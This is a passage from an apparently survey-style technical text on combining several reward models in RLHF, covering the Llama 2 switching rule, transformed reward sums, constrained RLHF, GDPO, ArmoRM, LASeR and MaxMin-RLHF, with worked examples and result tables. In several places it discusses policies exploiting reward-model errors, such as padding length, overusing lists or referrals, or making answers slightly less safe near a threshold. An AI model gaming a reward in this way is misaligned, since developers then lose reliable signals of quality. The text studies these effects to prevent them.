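*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of an earlier family of chat models, describes a rule for combining reward models without setting weights. Meta collected over a million comparisons, with separate guidelines for judging helpfulness and safety. It trained a reward model for each because a single model would have had to learn both which answer is better and which prompts are attempts to elicit something harmful.

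Each reward model predicted preferences on its own subject better than the other model did, though the gap was small for safety. On held-out safety preferences, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On helpfulness preferences, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. When annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, the safety model was right on 94.3% of safety pairs and 64.6% of helpfulness pairs.

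During PPO, the reward for an answer came from only one of the two models. With R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the rule was:

- R = R_s if the prompt had a tag marking it as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if R_s < 0.15
- R = R_h otherwise

Meta then used the inverse of σ to convert R from a probability back to an unbounded score, and standardized the scores to balance them against the KL penalty.

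The rule gives an unsafe answer no credit for being helpful. Its protection depends on the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it. If such an answer was to an untagged prompt, only its helpfulness counted.

Switching also creates odd incentives near the threshold. Suppose an unhelpful answer to an untagged prompt has R_h = 0.05. With a safety score of 0.16, its reward is 0.05. With a safety score of 0.14, its reward is 0.14, so making a poor answer slightly less safe increases the reward. On tagged prompts, the rule doesn't use the helpfulness score. The safety score still partly reflected quality, because a tenth of the safety model's training data came from helpfulness comparisons. Meta found that including this data improved the model's accuracy when both answers were safe.

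### Turning a sum into a logical AND

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but change the scores that go into it. They start by stating what training should achieve. The policy should write what the reference policy would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule,

π(y | x, good) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)

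The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies π_ref by e^(reward/β). If the reward is the logarithm of P(good | x, y), this factor equals P(good | x, y) raised to the power 1/β, which is P(good | x, y) itself when β = 1.

Bradley-Terry scores supply the probability once the developer chooses a standard of comparison. Wang and colleagues call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer, whose score is r_ref(x). The probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), so the transformed reward is

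u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Subtracting the reference score also removes the free constant, which would otherwise distort a curved function like this one.

Far below the reference, the transformed score u rises by almost one point for each point of the original score r. Above the reference, u flattens and never exceeds zero. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With the original scores and β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by ten. With the transformed scores, it multiplies the ratio by 1.01. The transformation therefore limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting a reward model error that raises an already good score.

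To combine rewards for several properties, the developer adds up the transformed rewards. Each one is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in one respect, so their sum is the logarithm of the product of those probabilities. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and the answer, this product is the probability that the answer is good in every respect, so the sum behaves like a logical AND.

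The table compares two answers with both reference values at zero.

| | Lopsided answer | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 5 | 0.8 |
| Harmlessness reward | −3 | 0.8 |
| Plain sum | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Probability of being helpful enough | 99.3% | 69.0% |
| Probability of being harmless enough | 4.7% | 69.0% |
| Probability of both | 4.7% | 47.6% |
| Transformed sum | −3.06 | −0.74 |

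The plain sum favours the lopsided answer because its surplus in helpfulness outweighs its shortfall in harmlessness. After the transformation, a surplus adds almost nothing to the score, and the balanced answer scores 2.3 points higher. At β = 1, the plain sum multiplies the lopsided answer's probability relative to the balanced one by 1.5, while the transformed sum divides it by about ten.

Taking the minimum of the two rewards would also pick the balanced answer, but the two methods can disagree when an answer falls short on both properties. An answer with rewards of (−2, −2) has a higher minimum than one with (5, −3), but its transformed sum is lower (−4.25 against −3.06) because the sum counts both shortfalls.

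The reference values now serve as weights. If the developer lowers the harmlessness reference from 0 to −4, both answers count as harmless enough, and the lopsided one scores slightly higher, at −0.32 versus −0.38. Lowering one property's reference makes its reward level off sooner, so more of the optimization goes toward the other property.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each property and used PPO to train a small version of PaLM 2. For harmlessness alone, the reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, it was the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on the same prompt. When training for both properties, they used lower references because a policy that must satisfy both is less likely to reach the flat part of the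 curve too early.

The transformed sum was compared with a weighted sum that used the best of nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often at every KL divergence compared, and also in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. At high divergences, the weighted sum's results fell while the transformed sum kept its advantage.

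The gain at low divergences is probably due to the AND effect, since a policy that has changed little has had little chance to exploit errors. The policies trained on transformed rewards also had more balanced scores. In tests on one property at a time, the transformation reduced two behaviors that the reward models scored too highly: formatting answers as lists and telling people to see a therapist or other professional.

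The comparison favours the transformed sum in one respect, because a response must do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness to count as a success. A developer who would accept less harmlessness for much more helpfulness might prefer the weighted sum. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have shared their biases. However, in the tests on single properties, evaluation with a general language model produced the same result.

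The independence assumption matters when reward models overlap. If two of them measure nearly the same thing and each gives an answer a 70% chance of being good, the chance that it is good by both measures is close to 70%, but the formula gives 49% because it counts the shared property twice.

### Rewards that are useful only up to a threshold

The log-sigmoid curve makes each extra point of reward less valuable when the reward is already high, but the point still has some value. Another approach is to find the level at which a reward stops tracking quality and train the policy not to exceed it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this level the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

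They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward used a standard score called METEOR to measure how closely the wording matched a person's actual reply. The other measured whether the model's reply had the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question or giving information. They used the average of several other measures of wording and variety as a proxy for true quality.

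When Moskovitz and colleagues trained a policy on either reward alone, quality first rose and then fell. The two rewards were correlated, so the position of the peak for one also depended on the other. They therefore plotted quality against both rewards, fitted a smooth surface to the points, and used the coordinates of its highest point as the thresholds θ₁ and θ₂.

In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference policy while its average rewards meet the thresholds exactly. To train it, they use Lagrange multipliers, weights that change during training:

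L = −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + μ₁ · (E[r₁] − θ₁) + μ₂ · (E[r₂] − θ₂)

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multipliers to lower it. Suppose the threshold for a reward is 0.50 and the policy averages 0.40. The multiplier rises in proportion to the gap of 0.10, which puts more weight on that reward. If the average later reaches 0.55, the multiplier falls. It can become negative, and then training pushes the reward back down. In a second version, the thresholds are minimums and the multipliers cannot be negative, so training does not push a reward back down once it has passed its threshold.

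Both versions produced better text than PPO with fixed weights, and the version with exact thresholds was slightly better at the end. It also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Fixed weights suit a particular training length, because longer training eventually pushes the rewards past their proxy points. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made results worse, and so did setting them to the peaks from training on each reward alone. A third version, which maximized the weighted sum while keeping each reward below its threshold, was unstable and performed worse.

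Finding the thresholds took ten training runs, during which the researchers had to keep measuring true quality. They also gave PPO ten runs to find its best fixed weights, so the comparison was fair. To reduce the computation, they tried adjusting the thresholds within a single run, using a search method that tries new values and keeps those that improve quality. This run was twice the normal length, but it took only 256,000 steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten ordinary runs. The results were strong, but the search sometimes settled on a local peak, and with only two rewards there were few bad thresholds to avoid.

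Measuring quality is the main obstacle in ordinary RLHF. Automatic scores take little compute, but a developer who wants to know when people stop liking the answers has to keep asking people during training. Fitting the surface would also take far more measurements with ten rewards than with two.

Constraints are also useful when a limit comes from policy rather than from the reliability of a reward model. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives its objective as

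maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

where τ is the amount of harm the developer accepts. This limit applies to the average. If τ is zero, 99 answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 satisfy it. Later methods try to close this gap, for example by requiring the limit to hold with high confidence or by constraining the whole distribution of costs.

The mathematical guarantees for multipliers also apply to an average, taken over all training steps, rather than to the final policy, because the policy and the multipliers can keep circling the solution. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that developers cannot average a large model's parameters in this way, and instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026)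 keeps the multipliers for strict limits, gives the remaining rewards fixed weights, and changes the updates so that the final policy converges.

The method is also sensitive to how the multipliers are bounded. Moskovitz and colleagues used a smooth function to keep them between −1 and 1. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model built on a large language model, the smooth function made the multipliers react too slowly, and weights stayed high long after the policy had met the threshold. Cutting the values off at −1 and 1 worked better.

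### What group-based training does to a sum

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. An answer's advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and then normalize the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose a group contains two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same. Training therefore reinforces an answer that meets both goals only as strongly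 as one that meets a single goal.

Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

A = w₁ · A₁ + … + w_k · A_k

In the first case, only one reward differs between the answers, so the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. In the second, both differ, so the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable as the number of rewards grows. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

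(The paper also claims an advantage for three answers with rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where every total is 1. GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. But each reward is the exact opposite of the other, so after separate normalization they still cancel if the weights are equal.)

*Decomposer* (2026) points out that normalizing each reward separately also stops the one with the widest spread from dominating the total. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that conflicting rewards make the total's standard deviation very small. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 1.41 if they are uncorrelated. GRPO divides by the total's standard deviation, so any noise in the total becomes about three times as large as it would with uncorrelated rewards.

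Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the weight given to a reward. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem fail, and a small bonus gives them 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their advantages are the same as if the bonus had been a hundred times larger. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds that, in agents trained with GRPO, a bonus too small to matter in the total reward can still dominate the advantages. In GDPO the weights still have their effect because they are applied after normalization. But normalization still scales a reward that barely varies to the same spread as the others, whether its variation is meaningful or noise.

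### How much separate normalization helps

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored whether the model made the right calls, and another, 0 or 1, scored its format. The table shows averages over five runs on a public test of tool use.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
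| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps reward totals of 1 and 2 distinct, but the policy then never learned the format, probably because the reward for correct calls has six times the range of the format reward. Ordinary GRPO still gives the format reward full weight whenever all answers in a group tie on correctness, but GRPO without the division never does.

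On mathematics problems, the rewards were for a correct final answer and a length of at most 4,000 tokens. The trade-off is clearest on AIME, a difficult school competition. Each cell gives accuracy, then the percentage of answers that were too long.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
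| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

Both methods made answers much shorter but less accurate, and GDPO lost less accuracy. Across all five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten, less accurate in four, and tied in one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that with GDPO each reward contributes in proportion to its weight. This is true of the advantages, but not always of the trained policy's behavior. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem, so the policy learned it first at almost any weight.

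Changing the reward worked better. In another test, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, a strict form of logical AND. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Under the new reward, lowering the weight on length steadily relaxed the length limit.

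One test used programming problems and added a third reward, for code that ran without errors. Models trained with GRPO and GDPO passed almost the same share of test cases, but the GDPO models produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers on all four sets of problems. On CodeContests, for example, the error rate was 3.9% with GRPO and 2.5% with GDPO.

All these rewards came from automatic checks, not from learned reward models. Learned scores contain more noise, and normalization enlarges small differences between answers regardless of their cause. One way to address this, described in the *Guide*, is group ordinal policy optimization, which replaces the scores within a group with ranks. This limits the effect of a single extreme score but also treats a slight preference like a strong one.

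### Recipes that mix kinds of reward

A developer can add together the score from a learned reward model, marks from a rubric (a written list of criteria that a language model checks), and the results of automatic tests. These rewards have very different scales. Suppose four answers to a programming question get the scores below, and all three rewards have equal weight.

| Answer | Learned score | Share of rubric met | Tests passed | Plain sum | Sum after normalizing each reward |
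|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 6.4 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.53 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.89 |

The plain sum ranks the answers in the same order as the learned reward model, so the rubric and the tests have no effect on the ranking. After normalization, the answer that passes the tests and meets most of the rubric comes first. But the rubric now contributes more than the tests to the difference in score between the first two answers, so a careless grader could seriously distort the ranking.

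Published methods combine some of these techniques. *APE* (2026) trains a language model to rewrite people's requests for image generators. A model that can interpret images scores the generated images against a rubric-like list of test points, and GDPO treats the score on each point as a separate reward. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains a model that answers questions with a search engine, normalizing each reward separately before taking a weighted sum.

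Liu and colleagues report training DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model from 2025, with a combination of rule-based outcome checks, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so each reward's scale directly affects its influence.

The right balance can also change during training. *SAW* (2026) found that, with equal weights in a tool-calling task like the one above, the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing. It therefore adjusts the weights to the stage of training, whereas other methods adjust them to the prompt.

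## Choosing the weights by prompt or by group of people

A fixed weighted sum applies the same priorities to every prompt. Suppose two reward models score accuracy and caution. For a coding question, a working program with no warnings scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for caution, while a buggy program with many warnings scores 1 and 3. The working program wins only if accuracy has more than 60% of the weight. For a medical question, a bare list of doses scores 3 and 0, and a slightly less complete answer that explains when to see a doctor scores 2 and 1. The second answer wins only if accuracy has less than 50% of the weight, so no fixed weight picks the better answer to both questions.

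People can also want different responses to the same prompt. Some prefer a long explanation and others a single sentence, but weights chosen from the prompt alone are the same for everyone.

### A gate that reads the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that sets its weights separately for each prompt. ArmoRM adds a new output layer to an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters. The layer predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It is trained on absolute ratings, such as 4 out of 5 for honesty, which, unlike preference pairs, show how much better one answer is than another.

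A small network called a gate then turns the prompt into 19 positive weights that add up to one. The final score is

R(x, y) = g₁(x) · r₁′(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · r₁₉′(x, y)

where gᵢ(x) is the weight on objective i and rᵢ′ is its rating after a correction for length. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and left the rest of the network frozen. The gate uses numbers that the large network computes anyway while reading the prompt, so it adds almost no cost. It also never sees the answer, so a policy cannot shift the weights in its own favour by what it writes.

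The length correction is necessary because most of the ratings rise with verbosity, and a sum with positive weights would inherit that bias. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose

ArmoRM chooses λᵢ so that the corrected rating has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λᵢ would be the covariance of the original and verbosity ratings divided by the variance of the verbosity rating. For example, if helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1, verbosity has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.6, then λᵢ = 1.2 / 4 = 0.3.

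The correction holds on average over the reference data, but the corrected ratings can still favour length for a particular kind of prompt or among the unusual answers of a heavily optimized policy. The correction also removes any legitimate link between length and quality, such as when a proof is longer because it is complete.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the paired answers of RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on, 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. It gained 11.7 points over the Bradley-Terry model on difficult chat questions and 10.9 on reasoning, but lost 2.5 on easy chat. The comparison does not include a model that uses the same 19 ratings with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from the additional ratings and preference data.

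### How gated reward models have fared

ArmoRM led RewardBench when it appeared, but other reward models have since overtaken it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, built mostly from new prompts written by people, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the original test, partly because guessing now succeeds only 25% of the time. ArmoRM is not among the 21 models in the table of top scores, which range from 72.5 to 84.1. The highest score belongs to Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters, like ArmoRM.

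Several of the leading entries are general language models acting as judges. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares its method with seven reward models that it describes as top-tier. Six of them generate a written judgement, and the seventh is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Researchers still study ArmoRM because its ratings have names. For example, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests it and four other models for social bias.

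The names can mislead a reader who looks only at the gate's weights. Even if safety has a weight of 0.7, it does not affect the choice between two equally safe answers. *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) therefore proposes explaining these models' decisions by comparing how much each objective contributes to each response's score.

A high benchmark score also does not guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the score on their benchmark and the quality of answers chosen by best-of-16. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified weak reward models, but models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models produced poor policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Wang and colleagues report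 no policy trained on ArmoRM, so its original result shows only that it ranks answers well.

### Selecting one reward model at a time

A developer can also learn which single reward model to use for each prompt, instead of mixing scores. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide the available plays between trying each machine and using the one that has paid best so far. In LASeR, each reward model corresponds to a slot machine.

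Training repeats four steps:

1. The bandit picks one reward model for a batch of 16 prompts.
2. The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt, and the chosen reward model ranks them.
3. The policy trains on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked answers with direct preference optimization.
4. The bandit receives the negative of the training loss as its payout, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

To pick a reward model, the bandit averages the policy's internal representations of the prompts into a list of numbers c. It then chooses the reward model k with the highest value of

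c · θ_k + α · √(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c)

The first term is the bandit's predicted reward for such prompts, based on past results. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A_k accumulates the prompts on which the bandit has used model k, so the bonus for a prompt shrinks as the bandit uses that model on more prompts like it. The coefficient α sets how much the bandit explores.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with four reward models of 7 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on tests of everyday reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge.

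| Source of the preference pairs | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean score of all four | 73.7 |
| One reward model picked at random for each batch | 74.7 |
| Zephyr, the highest of the four on RewardBench | 74.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 75.1 |
| Pairs on which the four rankings agree most | 75.4 |
| LASeR | 76.3 |

On everyday requests to a chatbot, the LASeR policy's answers won 72.7% of comparisons against the policy trained on the mean score and 56.3% against the policy trained with Zephyr. Training with LASeR also took about half as long as training on the mean score, because only one reward model had to score each answer. The bandit made plausible choices, using Qwen1.5 for about half of the mathematics prompts and preferring two other models for creative writing.

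The mean was a weak baseline in this test. Each reward model's score was the log probability it gave the answer, so the model with the widest range of scores may have dominated the average. The agreement-based method avoids this problem by using only rankings, and it came within one point of LASeR.

The bandit's reward measures how easily the policy learned to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, not whether the preferences were right. The loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where m is the margin by which the policy has learned to favour the preferred answer. Suppose one reward model ranks answers by correctness, which is hard to learn, and the margin reaches 0.5, while another ranks them by length and the margin reaches 2. The losses are 0.47 and 0.13, so the bandit learns to choose the model that ranks by length.

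On reasoning tasks, the loss has a second term, which is low when the policy already assigns the preferred answer a high probability. This favours reward models that score highly the answers the policy tends to give. Relatedly, Nguyen and colleagues warn that the bandit may wrongly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy.

The loss does help the bandit avoid random errors, because preferences that follow no pattern are hard to learn and so produce a high loss. When Nguyen and colleagues added random noise to the scores, LASeR's accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a method that used the reward models in a fixed order. A consistent bias does not raise the loss in this way. For each prompt, LASeR needs at least one reward model that agrees with human judgement, and the loss must lead the bandit to choose that model.

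Nguyen and colleagues also tried setting the bandit's reward to the actual difference in correctness between the preferred and the rejected answer. Surprisingly, this lowered average accuracy to 73.9%. This may be because the difference is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, which gives the bandit little to learn from.

### Learning the weights from preferred answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, return to mixing, but train a separate small network to predict the weights from the prompt. To create its training targets, they take answers that people preferred in existing data and score each one with K reward models. The target weight for objective k is

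w_k = e^(r_k/τ) / (e^(r₁/τ) + … + e^(r_K/τ))

with τ = 0.1. The idea is that a preferred answer already strikes the right balance for its prompt, so its highest scores reveal which objectives matter there. Once trained, the network supplies weights for new prompts, and the policy trains on the resulting weighted sum.

This inference can go wrong because the formula leaves out the rejected answer. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for honesty, and the rejected one scores 0.8 and 0.2. The answers differ only in honesty, but the formula gives helpfulness 88% of the weight. ArmoRM's gate avoids this problem because it learns from both answers in each pair.

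The formula also depends on the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores. Adding 0.4 to every honesty score changes no preference but reverses the weights, giving honesty 88%.

Despite these weaknesses, the method did well in tests. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reward models for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4o judged the answers on three public benchmarks. The first two columns give win rates against older GPT models, with the first corrected for length, and the third gives a score out of 10.

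| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations only | 34.1 | 48.5 | 7.71 |
| PPO with a single reward model | 39.8 | 55.3 | 7.81 |
| Four reward models, equal weights | 44.8 | 44.2 | 7.20 |
| Four reward models, predicted weights | 50.4 | 63.5 | 7.93 |

Predicted weights beat equal weights by a wide margin, but equal weights did worse than no preference training on two of the benchmarks. The comparison does not include a fixed set of weights chosen by trial, which might have closed part of the gap. On Arena-Hard, the best competing method, which learns directly from preference pairs, reached 62.0%.

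Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of weights that depend on the prompt. Let w*(x) be the ideal weights for prompt x, and let the gap be the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for those weights, averaged over prompts. The theorem gives two inequalities:

gap with fixed weights ≥ K · E‖w*(x) − w_fixed‖²

gap with predicted weights ≥ K · C² · O(log(1/δ) / N)

N is the number of training examples for the weight predictor, K and C are constants, and the inequalities hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu and colleagues conclude that the second gap approaches zero as N grows, but this does not follow, because both inequalities are lower bounds. Under the second inequality, the gap is at least an amount that shrinks as N grows, so the gap itself could remain large. Proving that it approaches zero would require an upper bound.

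The theorem assumes that changing the weights always changes the reward by at least a proportional amount, that the training objective is strongly curved around its optimum, and that the objective never falls below C. The proof also requires every possible answer to have a probability of at least some c > 0. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token answers, so c can be at most one in 2.5 billion. K is proportional to c², so even the bound for fixed weights is practically zero. Another difficulty is that the training targets equal the ideal weights w* only if the scores of preferred answers reveal what mattered.

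Even without these assumptions, the best prompt-dependent weights are at least as good as the best fixed ones, because a network that reads the prompt can ignore it and output the same weights every time. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) proves a result of this kind for merged policies. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds the better weights.

### A reward model for each group of raters

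All these methods assume that a prompt has one right set of priorities. If raters fall into groups with different preferences, a single reward model learns their average. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how far a policy trained on that average falls short for a particular group. The bound is proportional to ε · (1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of the other groups, so it is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

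They demonstrated the effect with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's preferences and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model predicted the smaller group's preferences less accurately than random guessing would.

Their method first learns a separate reward model for each group, without knowing who belongs to which. The developer sets the number of groups, and the algorithm alternates between two steps:

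- assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together
- retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it

For example, if one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the products are 0.34 and 0.06, so the algorithm assigns the rater to the first model's group. In the experiments, the algorithm sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds.

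The policy then trains on

maximize (lowest of the groups' average rewards) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy with PPO, using that group's reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues take this rule from egalitarian theories of social choice, which judge a society by how well its worst-off members do. The rule resembles the minimum rule for noisy estimates but compares averages over all prompts, so a group can still do badly on some of them.

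### A majority of 90% and a minority of 10%

Suppose 90% of raters like long answers and 10% like short ones. A third kind of answer opens with a one-sentence summary and then gives the details.

| Answer | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average over all raters | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | −2 | 1.6 | −2 |
| Short | −2 | 2 | −1.6 | −2 |
| Summary, then details | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

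When raters compare the long answer with the short one, about 89% of their choices favour the long one. A single reward model therefore scores the long answer about 2 points higher, although the true difference is 4 for the majority and −4 for the minority. The model ranks the long answer first and the compromise second. The worst-off rule selects the compromise, which is one point worse than the long answer for each member of the majority and three points better for each member of the minority.

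If only the long and short answers exist, with no compromise between them, the rule makes the policy write each one half the time, which gives both groups an average of 0. The average over all raters drops from 1.6 to 0, and half the time nine people in ten get an answer they dislike. The result would be the same if the minority made up 0.1% of the raters, because group size does not appear in the objective.

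A faulty reward model can influence training as much as a small group can. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is likely to be the least accurate. If that model underrates the current policy, training concentrates on raising the model's scores, even where they are wrong. If the policy learns to exploit the model, the group appears well off, and training shifts to the other groups while the first group's real satisfaction falls.

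The free constant in Bradley-Terry scores affects this rule as it does the minimum rule for ensembles. For example, subtracting 5 from all the minority model's scores would make the rule pick the short answer. The published algorithm compares the averages directly, so the reward models must share a zero and a scale.

One reply is that an egalitarian rule is meant to ignore group size, since a minority's interests shouldn't count for less because it is small. This answers the complaint about small groups but not the one about faulty reward models. Using only a few reward models can also help prevent a very small group from having too much influence. With two models, ten unusual raters among ten thousand would be unlikely to get their own, but their preferences would then have almost no influence.

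A developer could also soften the minimum with the formula that Hahami and colleagues derived for ensembles, using the group sizes η as the starting weights:

R = −τ · log(η₁ · e^(−r₁/τ) + η₂ · e^(−r₂/τ))

At τ = 1, the long answer scores 0.15 and the compromise 1, so the compromise wins. If the minority is only 0.1%, the long answer scores 1.95 and wins. The rule protects a minority of 10% without letting a tiny one decide the outcome. But someone has to choose τ, and none of the experiments described here tests the rule on groups of raters.

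Experiments with MaxMin-RLHF suggest that the majority need not lose much. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case, because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted.

In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, an open chat model, for three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the original model. The table shows win rates in percent, with the majority group listed first.

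| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward model, majority ten times as large | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF had the highest win rate for the minority in every pair. For the majority, it did better than both single reward models in the table, but in each pair another single reward model, trained with a majority two or six times as large as the minority, beat it by at most about one point. According to the description of the experiment, the reward models in MaxMin-RLHF learned from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where the minority gains 2 to 8 points instead of 10 to 15. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.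 The consistent direction of the minority's gains is therefore stronger evidence than their size.

If two groups want opposite things, any single policy disappoints one of them. The alternative is to find out who is asking and apply that person's priorities. *MiCRo* (2025) combines a mixture of preference models with routing by context to learn personalized preferences.

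## Averaging the weights of policies trained on different rewards

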